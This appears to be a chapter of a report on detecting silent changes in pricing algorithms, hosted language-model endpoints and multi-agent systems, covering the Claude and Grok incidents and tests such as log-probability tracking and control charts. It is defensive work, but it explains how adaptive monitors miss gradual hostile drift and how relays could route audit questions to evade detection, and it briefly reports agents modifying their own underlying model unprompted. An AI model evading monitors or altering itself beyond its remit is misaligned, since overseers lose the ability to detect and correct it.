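Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in simulations how pricing programs can learn this behaviour. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation and adjusts it after every result. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to cooperate. When one cut its price, the other retaliated with lower prices for a limited time, and then both returned to high prices. Clark and Ershov explain that fast retaliation makes undercutting unattractive because the higher profits from it last only briefly.

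A program of this kind responds to prices and does not represent the possibility that a rival has installed new software. It will therefore treat a price cut caused by an update like any other cut.

Suppose two stations each earn 11 cents a litre and sell 500 litres an hour. Station A installs new software, which tests a price 2 cents lower to measure how customers respond. For five minutes, until Station B reacts, A attracts all the customers and earns about €3 more than usual. B's software then matches the cut, and both stations keep the lower price for six hours before returning to the old one. In those six hours, each station sells 3,000 litres and earns €60 less than it would have at the old price.

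B could avoid this by waiting an hour to see whether the cut lasts. But if A knew that B would wait, it could undercut B on purpose. In that hour A would earn 9 cents a litre on 1,000 litres, or €90 instead of €55, and B would sell nothing. So tolerance encourages exploitation here, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. Requiring several measures to change together, as the economists did, would not help B decide, because that takes weeks of data and B's software reacts in minutes.

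B can do better by retaliating briefly and then testing whether A will return to the old price. If B goes back to its higher price for five minutes and A does not follow, B loses about €4 of sales. If A does follow, the price war ends hours earlier. Meanwhile, B can track how often A changes its price and how fast it responds. If several of these measures have changed permanently, B should relearn A's behaviour instead of continuing to punish A for the change.

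The six-hour price war in the example costs the stations €120 but saves their customers the same amount. Software that recognised harmless updates more reliably would help keep prices high. A can't safely solve the problem by telling B that the cut was only a test, because the message could look like part of a price-fixing arrangement. Clark and Ershov note that competition authorities have focused on explicit communication between competitors.

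An update could also undo what the programs had learned. In the simulations, profit margins changed little for more than 500,000 rounds, or at least a year if each round lasted a few minutes. A newly installed program that had to learn from scratch might spend much of that time trying prices that its rival treated as attacks. Programs trained in advance would need less time but might have learned to respond to a rival that behaves differently.

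### Language models and changes partway through

Language models can set prices without this long training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists the training time of Q-learning agents, and the risk that competitors will exploit them, as practical barriers that newer AI systems may avoid. But editing a language model's prompt can change its behaviour, so a rival might face a different pricing policy from one hour to the next.

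According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), existing studies of collusion typically assume that the competing agents are identical or nearly so. That assumption fails once one firm replaces its model or rewrites its prompt. The paper bases its own analysis partly on differences in patience, because firms will give up the quick profit from undercutting only if they care enough about later profits.

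A simple model shows how a change in patience could end high prices. Two firms sell the same product and split a daily profit of M equally. A firm that undercuts takes all of M until its rival responds k days later, after which a permanent price war leaves both with nothing. Each firm values a euro tomorrow at δ euros today. Keeping the high price is at least as profitable as undercutting if:

(M/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ M (1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ)

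This simplifies to δ^k ≥ 1/2. If the rival takes five days to respond, a firm with δ = 0.9 will keep the high price, because 0.9^5 is 0.59. If an edited prompt lowers δ to 0.8, the figure drops to 0.33 and the firm does better by undercutting. A number in the prompt set each agent's patience in the negotiation experiments described earlier. The rival would see the price cut but not the prompt edit that caused it. If the rival responded within three days, even the less patient firm would keep the high price, since 0.8^3 is 0.51. Fast retaliation can therefore prevent an update from showing up in prices, even though the firm has become more inclined to undercut.

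People can cause similar switches by overruling their software. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants in a market experiment chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. In the version where they could hand over their pricing decisions, prices were higher at first than in the other versions. But prices fell in later games wherever an algorithm was available, as participants repeatedly overrode its decisions or undercut its prices, and fewer kept using it. Each override would appear to a rival's software as an unexplained change of policy, and the old policy could return whenever the person handed control back.

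## Language models that change behind a fixed name

A firm that lets a language model set prices or negotiate usually rents the model from a provider. The firm's software sends text to an endpoint, a network address plus a model name, and gets text back. The provider can change almost everything behind the endpoint while keeping the name. The firm's agent may then behave differently without the firm knowing, so even an honest firm can't warn its counterparts.

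Hosted models are easier to test than a rival's trading or pricing program because anyone who pays can query them as often as needed. Researchers have used this access to build tests that can detect a single step of retraining, and one of these tests costs about 14 cents a year to run.

### What can change behind an endpoint

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The text the user sees depends on every part of the service listed in the table.

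| Part of the service | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The provider retrains the model or substitutes another |
| Numerical precision | The provider rounds the weights more coarsely to save money, which is called quantisation |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation | An employee adds a sentence |
| Filters | New software blocks or rewrites some answers |
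| Routing | Some requests go to servers with different settings |
| Hardware and supporting software | The same weights run on another kind of chip, which rounds differently |

Comparing answers before and after a change usually doesn't show which part of the system caused the difference. In two incidents in 2025, the companies traced large changes in behaviour to something other than new weights.

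### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report, the company blamed bugs and denied ever lowering quality on purpose. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes three separate faults:

1. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent more of them astray. The share peaked at 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
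2. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. Stray Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.
3. In the same week, a software update exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. Two steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could disagree about which token was the most probable. That token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether.

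Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Its regular evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault produced different symptoms on different machines. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load balancing. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and has to check every change on all of them (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

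An outsider would also have struggled to detect the problem, at least in the first weeks. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a sample of 250 independent requests would contain two misrouted ones on average, too few to noticeably change the overall pattern of answers. But about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, and the routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have later messages sent there too. One user's history could therefore contain much stronger evidence than a pooled sample, for the same reason that a buyer does better with a separate detector for each of a supplier's servers.

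### Changed instructions for Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok's instructions there changed unexpectedly three times in 2025. In February, they included an order to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, which xAI blamed on its staff, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025).

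On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, an xAI employee altered Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes its reply to a question about a baseball player's salary. The behaviour stopped within a few hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process. The company then promised to publish Grok's system prompts, according to IT-Online.

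The July incident resembled Knight Capital's because an update revived something obsolete. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that a change late on 7 July to the software that feeds Grok had brought back old instructions about how to treat users' posts. Grok then praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, and xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If so, a test of the bare model through xAI's paid service would probably have found nothing wrong.

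People noticed these changes without a statistical test because the replies were public and bizarre. A more careful instruction could have gone undetected for far longer. If a new prompt affects answers on only one topic, conversations about anything else will look the same as before. Similarly, if a supplier's new agent differs only in how it treats a €60 offer, a buyer who never makes that offer will see no change in the trading record.

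### The 2023 ChatGPT study

Public debate about silent updates had begun in 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the best-known test, they asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. In the revised paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

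Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had tested only primes, so it could not distinguish a loss of ability from a change in the model's usual answer. The revised results support them on this point. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper gives 99.7%, but the two figures it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, sum to 98.7%.) It was therefore right about 99.8% of the composite numbers and 2.4% of the primes, so its overall score depended mostly on the proportion of primes in the test.

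The March version did more than favour one answer, however, because always giving the same answer would have scored 50% on the balanced test. Telling it to think step by step had raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June the same instruction made practically no difference, and the average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to about four. GPT-4 had mostly stopped working through the steps before it answered. This was a change in behaviour, and the experiment doesn't establish whether another prompt could have reversed it. A firm relying on the old prompt would have lost just as much accuracy either way, but a change in behaviour may be much easier to repair than a loss of ability.

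The study also did not catch a secret model change. OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Detecting undisclosed changes requires repeated testing, which is expensive with benchmarks. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

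### Comparing two samples of answers

A user can check whether an endpoint has changed without marking its answers as right or wrong. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect one sample of answers from a reference and another from the endpoint, then test whether both could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be the same endpoint at an earlier date or, if the developer has published the weights, a copy that the user runs.

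The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then combines three averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (similarity of two old answers) + (similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (similarity of an old and a new answer)

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero. If two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers at 14, and an old and a new answer at 10, the MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6.

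A permutation test can establish whether an MMD of 6 is larger than chance would produce. The user pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone gives an MMD of 6 or more. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the splits, the difference between the old and new answers counts as statistically significant.

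Comparing answers position by position misses some changes. Suppose an old model answers "accept today" and "refuse tomorrow" equally often, and a new one answers "accept tomorrow" and "refuse today" equally often. Each word is as common at each position as before, so the MMD is zero, although the two models never give the same answer. A method that treats only identical answers as matches would detect this change, but it needs far more data when answers are long, because two long answers are hardly ever identical.

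In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with answers of up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected light retraining more than half the time, even when the new training data consisted of computer code and the test prompts did not. When one model replaced another, the test always detected the change, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

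The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these. Some endpoints differed from the published weights more than a completely different model would have.

### One letter and its log-probabilities

An answer shows which token the model picked but not how probable it was. If a change raises a token's probability from 40% to 41%, a user who sees no probabilities needs about 19,000 answers from each version before the difference reaches two standard errors. Some providers also return the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities) for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The same change appears there directly as a rise of 0.025.

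The numbers fluctuate even if nothing has changed. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also go to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average over repeated requests:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, with its log-probabilities. Repeat this to build up a sample.
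2. Collect a second sample later in the same way.
3. For each token, average its log-probability within each sample. If a reply doesn't list the token, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Run a permutation test on the result.

If three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first sample and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 in the second, the statistic is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2.

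A single-letter prompt can detect changes such as retraining on legal documents because retraining and quantisation usually alter all of a model's weights slightly, which affects its response to almost any input. Prompts of up to 33 tokens performed only about one percentage point better.

Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark of small model modifications, to compare detection methods. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models, made by retraining on between one and 512 examples, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise to them. A method's score is the probability that its statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table compares log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

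| Method | TinyChange score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, but the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking was also far more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected when about 0.1% of a model's weights had been deleted, whereas the algebra questions needed about 6% and model equality testing 50%. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a common form of retraining that makes much smaller changes to the model.

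The annual costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1 and on sending each prompt once an hour. A sample of ten replies per prompt therefore takes ten hours to collect. A full test every hour would cost about 20 times as much, still less than $3 a year for log-probability tracking.

### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. Each hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24. They counted a change only if the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year.

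When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody outside the providers can say how many of the 37 were real updates. One of the 37, at the provider Chutes, changed only how the tokens appeared as text, not their probabilities.

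Models with published weights accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, but they also made up most of the sample. Endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI accounted for less than a quarter of the monitoring time and had one suspected change between them, or about 0.1 per endpoint per year, compared with 1.1 for the other endpoints. The higher rate may reflect how particular hosting companies operate more than anything about open models.

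The strict threshold keeps false alarms rare but misses small changes. Comparing each day only with the day before could also miss a gradual change, like the fall in the supplier's acceptance rate. Comparing each day with a fixed sample from the first week would solve this second problem.

Access is the main obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test there more expensive.

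### Inputs on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a way to get similar sensitivity from ordinary answers. The method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), searches for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. A tiny change in the model can break the tie and make the model choose the same token every time.

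It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of token. The model divides every score by the temperature T before it converts the scores to probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention and the first leads by a gap g, the model picks it with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

In a tie, g is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. If an update then raises g to 0.01, p rises only to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, which would be hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises to 73%, and at 0.001 it rises to more than 99.99%.

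A low temperature can hide a small change in the model if one token is clearly ahead. With a gap of 1 between the top two logits and a temperature of 0.01, the model picks the leading token practically every time. It does the same after the gap moves to 1.01, so its answers don't reveal the change.

For small changes, the evidence in each answer is proportional to p(1 − p)/T². Dividing by T² magnifies the change, and p(1 − p) measures how much the answers vary. The table gives this quantity for a tie and for a clear leader.

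| Temperature | Tied tokens | One token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | practically 0 |

Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for a full vocabulary, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit if two or more tokens are equally likely and more likely than the rest, and shrinks to zero if a single token is most likely. This holds for almost every small change in the weights, so the user does not need to know in advance what kind of update to expect.

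Computers round the scores, and small fluctuations between identical requests can change which of two tokens scores highest. A user can therefore find border inputs by trial and error, even though exact ties should almost never occur in theory, where scores can take any value. B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token.

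It then sends each border input 50 times to learn which tokens normally appear. To check for a change, it sends the input again and looks for tokens that appear in only one of the two samples. This rule needs more than a handful of new answers. If two tokens are equally likely and the model hasn't changed, three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time, causing a false alarm. With ten new answers, the false alarm rate falls to 0.2%.

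The experiments used five prompts, with only three new answers to each. The researchers measured how far each prompt's token frequencies had moved, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the five distances. If a prompt has two equally likely tokens, three answers from an unchanged model give a distance of 0.25 on average. If the model now always gives one of those two tokens, the distance is 0.5, and if it always gives a new token, the distance is 1.

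On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models and even smaller modifications, B3IT scored 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. It scored 0.87 even when the change was a single step of retraining. A zero-temperature version of model equality testing, the next best method that used only answers, scored 0.61 at the same cost and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking was slightly more accurate than B3IT where it was available.

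Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which offered 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints, though testing some of these required paying for the extra tokens the model uses to reason before answering. Two endpoints hid this reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

The monitoring trial came before this search and tested a smaller group of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight appeared to change. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes, in which it began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. The old name kept working, so customers who had not read the announcement would not have known they were using another model. Two of the other changes involved the same DeepSeek model at different providers and may have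 been a similar substitution.

To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if the distance stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more. That rule would have missed the May and July changes to Grok, which each lasted less than a day, even if the trial had covered Grok on X itself.

### Relays that resell access

Many customers buy access to language models through a relay, a company that passes requests on to several providers. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and use a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for this. The test needs a trusted source for the advertised model, such as its developer's own endpoint.

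The test uses simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as picking a number, letter or colour. Language models are poor at choosing at random, and the answers they pick most often vary from model to model. The auditor asks five such questions 1,000 times each at the trusted endpoint and stores the results. In a later audit, the auditor asks the relay each question 50 times and compares the answer frequencies with the stored ones using a chi-squared test, which gives one p-value per question. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sources behave identically.

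The auditor then has to combine five p-values into one decision. A simple average could hide a clear result, because some questions may not distinguish the two models in question. Miao and colleagues transform each p-value so that very small ones dominate:

T = average of tan[π(0.5 − p)]

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the average is 0.4, but the combined p-value is 0.005. The auditor would conclude that the relay's answers differ from those of the advertised model.

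The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, substituting each one for every other. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. It cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 for stored results that the auditor can reuse.

A relay can also save money by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. In simulations, the stored frequencies were enough to estimate the share of requests substituted. When half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and three with 200. This method can measure a partial change, like the one on Knight's eighth server, if the auditor has already recorded the substitute model.

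The audit cannot prove that a relay has cheated, because harmless settings have similar effects. Miao and colleagues changed only the model's configuration. The minor changes included neutral system prompts and shorter output limits, and some of them led to frequent alarms for three of the four models. The audit rejected the genuine DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time when the model was told, for example, to answer in lower case or in a standard data format.

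Relays may also learn to recognise the questions and send them to the genuine model, since few ordinary customers ask for a random colour 50 times. Model equality testing is less vulnerable to this because customers can use prompts from their normal work, but it costs more.

### What an agent can test across a negotiation

The purchasing agent can't run these tests on the supplier's agent in the usual way. The supplier's software adds its own instructions, price list and negotiation history to each message, so the purchasing agent controls only a small part of the prompt. It also can't set the temperature and doesn't receive log-probabilities. If it sent the letter "x" every hour, it would at best get a request for clarification. It can't go back to an earlier point in the conversation and repeat a question, so two replies may differ because the negotiation has moved on.

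A buyer could apply the idea behind the relay test by adding a harmless choice to its normal orders. Suppose it always asks whether the supplier would prefer to deliver on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. The old agent chooses these days 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and its replacement chooses them 30%, 50% and 20% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.19, so a CUSUM with the threshold of 9.2 used earlier would take about 50 orders to detect the replacement, compared with 88 using the fall in acceptances. The question doesn't inconvenience the buyer if any day will do. But the answers might also shift because the supplier's warehouse has become busy on Tuesdays, and a new agent that consults the same delivery schedule might choose exactly as the old one did.

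If the buyer knows which hosted model the supplier's agent uses, it can test that endpoint directly for a few cents or dollars a year. Whether it knows depends on what the supplier and the provider disclose. An alarm from this test means only that something behind the endpoint has changed. Chauvin and colleagues flag new hardware as well as new weights, because either can affect whether a researcher's results are reproducible. The buyer should care only if the change alters its own best response. After an alarm, it should therefore keep its model of the supplier, make the detector that tracks acceptances more sensitive for a while, and relearn only if acceptances change too.

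An agent can also change a great deal while its endpoint stays the same. In spring 2026, users again complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, and states that "The API was not impacted." On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores by 3% on one of its evaluations. Tests of the endpoint with fixed prompts and settings during these weeks should have shown no change.

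Some tests examine more than an agent's text. *AgentProv* (2026), for example, applies an MMD test to the tools an agent chooses. But a supplier's agent can change strategy because of something it has read or stored. Suppose it keeps notes between negotiations and records that the buyer accepted a price rise without arguing. In the next negotiation it asks for more, though its weights, system prompt and hardware have not changed. The log-probabilities for the letter "x" would be the same on both days, even though the agent had begun to reject the buyer's €80 offers.

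## Groups of language-model agents

A supplier's agent can change strategy because it remembers that a customer accepted a price rise, and tests of its language model can miss the change. Such changes become more common when many agents with memory talk to one another, because each may store the others' answers. Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore treat an agent as a whole system, whose behaviour can shift with its model, tools or surroundings. For example, a web search may return new pages, a database may gain an entry, or another agent may pass on news.

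A simulation in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) illustrates why useful agents keep changing. Five agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini throughout. Between them, they began with the answers to 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that kept changing, like a question about today's weather. At each step, agents asked one another five questions. When they stored an answer only if they didn't already have one, their accuracy on the changing questions soon fell to about 20%, no better than chance. When they stored every new answer and favoured recent ones, they stayed much more accurate, but their behaviour never settled. A monitor that compared them with a baseline from the first few hundred steps would raise alarms even though the agents were working properly.

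Even an agent's owner may not know that it has been updated. In controlled experiments described in Irregular's September 2026 report, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, agents changed their own underlying model without instructions to do so.

### One map for many agents and dates

The tests in the previous section compare one endpoint with its own past. Bridgeford and Helm's method, the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS), compares many agents at many dates together. The observer can question the agents but can't look inside them. It works as follows:

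1. Put the same questions to every agent at every date, and ask each question several times, because the answers vary.
2. Turn each answer into a vector (a list of numbers) with an embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors.
3. Average the vectors of each agent's repeated answers to a question. Each agent then has one table per date, with a row for each question.
4. Compute the distance between every pair of tables, including tables for the same agent at different dates. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.
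5. Give each agent one point per date on a map with only a few dimensions, so that the distances on the map match the distances between tables as closely as possible.

If D_ij is the distance between tables i and j, the last step chooses the points z to minimise:

Σ ( ‖z_i − z_j‖ − D_ij )²

Suppose there are two questions and each answer's embedding is a single number. On Monday, agents A and B both average 1 on the first question and 2 on the second. On Friday, A averages 4 and 6, while B's averages are unchanged. The distance between A's Monday and Friday tables is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the distance between B's is zero, so both agents start at the same point on the map and only A moves.

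To test whether a single agent moved, the observer runs a permutation test, shuffling the agent's answers between the two dates and recalculating the distance between its two points after each shuffle. A second test compares the cloud of points for a whole group at the two dates. To find out what chance would produce, the observer swaps each member's two dates with probability one half. The group test needs much less computation because the map stays the same, but it would miss two members that exchanged positions, since the cloud would not change.

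Both tests rely on averages, which can hide a change. If an agent that always gave moderate answers begins to alternate between two extremes, its average vector and its place on the map may barely change.

In simulations where half of the agents changed and half did not, the single-agent test performed nearly as well as an "oracle" that knew how the data had been generated. With only five agents, it detected a small change nearly four times as often as a standard method that tests each question separately, which detected it less than 15% of the time. The TDKPS test was set to allow 5% false alarms but produced between 5% and 10%, so in a group of 99 unchanged agents it would flag about five to ten each time. Using some of the answers to draw the map and the rest for the test lowers the rate to about 5% but makes the test somewhat less sensitive. The group test kept its false-alarm rate to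 5% in most settings.

### Imitation members of Congress during COVID-19

Bridgeford and Helm also tried the method on a real event. They built 99 agents, each imitating a member of the US Congress. All ran on the same unchanged model, Ministral-8B, and each had a database of its member's tweets. At 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, two in each year, the agents answered 100 questions on public health, 100 on general politics and 100 on sweets and chocolate. They answered each question 25 times per date, for a total of about 10.4 million answers. With each question, an agent received the two most relevant tweets its member had posted up to that date, so only new tweets could change its answers.

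The COVID-19 pandemic should have shifted answers about public health more than answers about chocolate. The researchers ranked the 13 intervals between dates by the agents' average movement, then checked whether the largest movements came closest to April 2021, the middle of the pandemic's first two years. The table gives the correlation as Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

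| Topic of the questions | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The contrast with chocolate is good evidence that the map captured a real change, but the contrast with general politics is weaker evidence. With 13 intervals, a correlation of this kind has a standard error of about 0.2, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.34 could easily be due to chance. The pandemic also affected politics in general, so some correlation there is unsurprising.

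The test found changes on all three topics, even chocolate. Some of these were probably false alarms, and the rest may be due only to a different pair of tweets in the prompt. A statistically significant result therefore doesn't mean that a change matters. The control topics made it possible to connect the shift with the pandemic, and an observer who had asked only about chocolate would have missed it.

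Like the endpoint tests, the method doesn't show what caused a change. The cause was clear here because the model and the rest of the setup stayed fixed. The method also treats every question as independent, which suited these agents because they kept no record of earlier ones. An agent with memory might answer a question differently the 25th time because it remembers the first 24. A supplier's agent would probably stop cooperating with a buyer that asked it 2,500 questions on one topic.

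### Control limits that follow normal drift

A test between two dates asks whether an agent has changed at all, and for agents that learn the answer is nearly always yes. Helm and colleagues ask instead whether the group is changing in an unusual way. They adapt the control chart, a tool that W. A. Shewhart described in 1931 for monitoring factory production. First they reduce the map of all the agents to one number per time step, so that similar states of the group get similar numbers. The chart raises an alarm when the latest number falls outside these limits:

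mean of a reference period ± k × standard deviation of that period

A larger k makes the chart less sensitive. Fixed limits use an early stretch of normal operation as the reference period. In the simulation of agents that kept learning, fixed limits based on steps 100 to 300 soon produced repeated false alarms as the group drifted away from its early state. Adaptive limits always use the most recent stretch, here the last 200 steps. They moved with the group, and its readings mostly stayed inside them.

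The researchers then made one of the agents start giving a fixed phrase instead of real answers. The adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row when the change was abrupt. During a gradual change, its limits drifted along with the readings and it rarely raised an alarm. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the abrupt change, but with the gradual one it fell slowly and ended up lower. In 100 further simulated runs of each kind, with a simple stand-in for the language model, the gradual change raised fewer alarms than the abrupt one at every setting. At the least sensitive setting, it was almost indistinguishable from no change.

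An adaptive chart misses a slow enough change because the change becomes part of the baseline. An abrupt change also becomes part of the baseline, but later. Suppose the readings average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and k is 3, so the limits are 7 and 13. If the readings then jump to about 15 and stay there, the first alarm comes at once. But each new reading enters the reference period, which raises the mean and also raises the standard deviation, because the period now mixes two levels. After 13 readings at the new level, the upper limit has passed 15 and the alarms mostly stop. Helm and colleagues prove more generally that once the whole reference period lies after the change, alarms are no more frequent than if nothing had happened. The alarms can therefore stop even if the problem remains.

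CUSUM has the same problem if its baseline comes from recent data. If the baseline is fixed, legitimate learning accumulates as evidence of a change. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all genuine learning and catch every hostile change. They have proved only that adaptive charts like theirs cannot catch every hostile change. The proof assumes, among other things, that readings are independent and come from a stable distribution when nothing is wrong, which they acknowledge was not true even in their own simulation.

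An operator can still make slow changes easier to detect. Helm and colleagues suggest running an adaptive chart and a CUSUM side by side, because one may detect a change that the other misses. An operator could also keep a fixed baseline for questions whose correct answers never change (40 of the 50 in the simulation), since agents have no good reason to drift on them. This wouldn't help with questions that have no settled answer, such as what price to accept.

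The chart also monitors the group as a whole, so an alarm does not identify the agent responsible. The researchers built the map using data from all time steps, including later ones. A live monitor would have to fix the map in advance, and an agent that was already misbehaving at that point would distort the standard for judging it later.

### Language models facing a switching opponent

Most agents have no outside monitor that can question their counterparts at will, so they have to notice a change during the interaction. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave a language model the history of the game and asked for its next move. Partway through, the opponent switched from one standard strategy to another. Ten people faced the same kind of switch.

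| Player | Rounds to recover after the switch | Cooperative moves after the switch | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 66.8% | 4.01 |
| Humans | 5.4 ± 1.1 | 62.3% | 3.76 |

On these figures the model adapted faster than people, as the paper's abstract states. But the introduction states that the models adapted more slowly, and the list of contributions describes them as worse at adapting. The text also states that people cooperated more after the switch, but the table shows them cooperating less. The payoffs seem too high as well. If both columns cover the same player and the same rounds, a player that cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can average at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 = 3.66 points under the game's rules, not 4.01.

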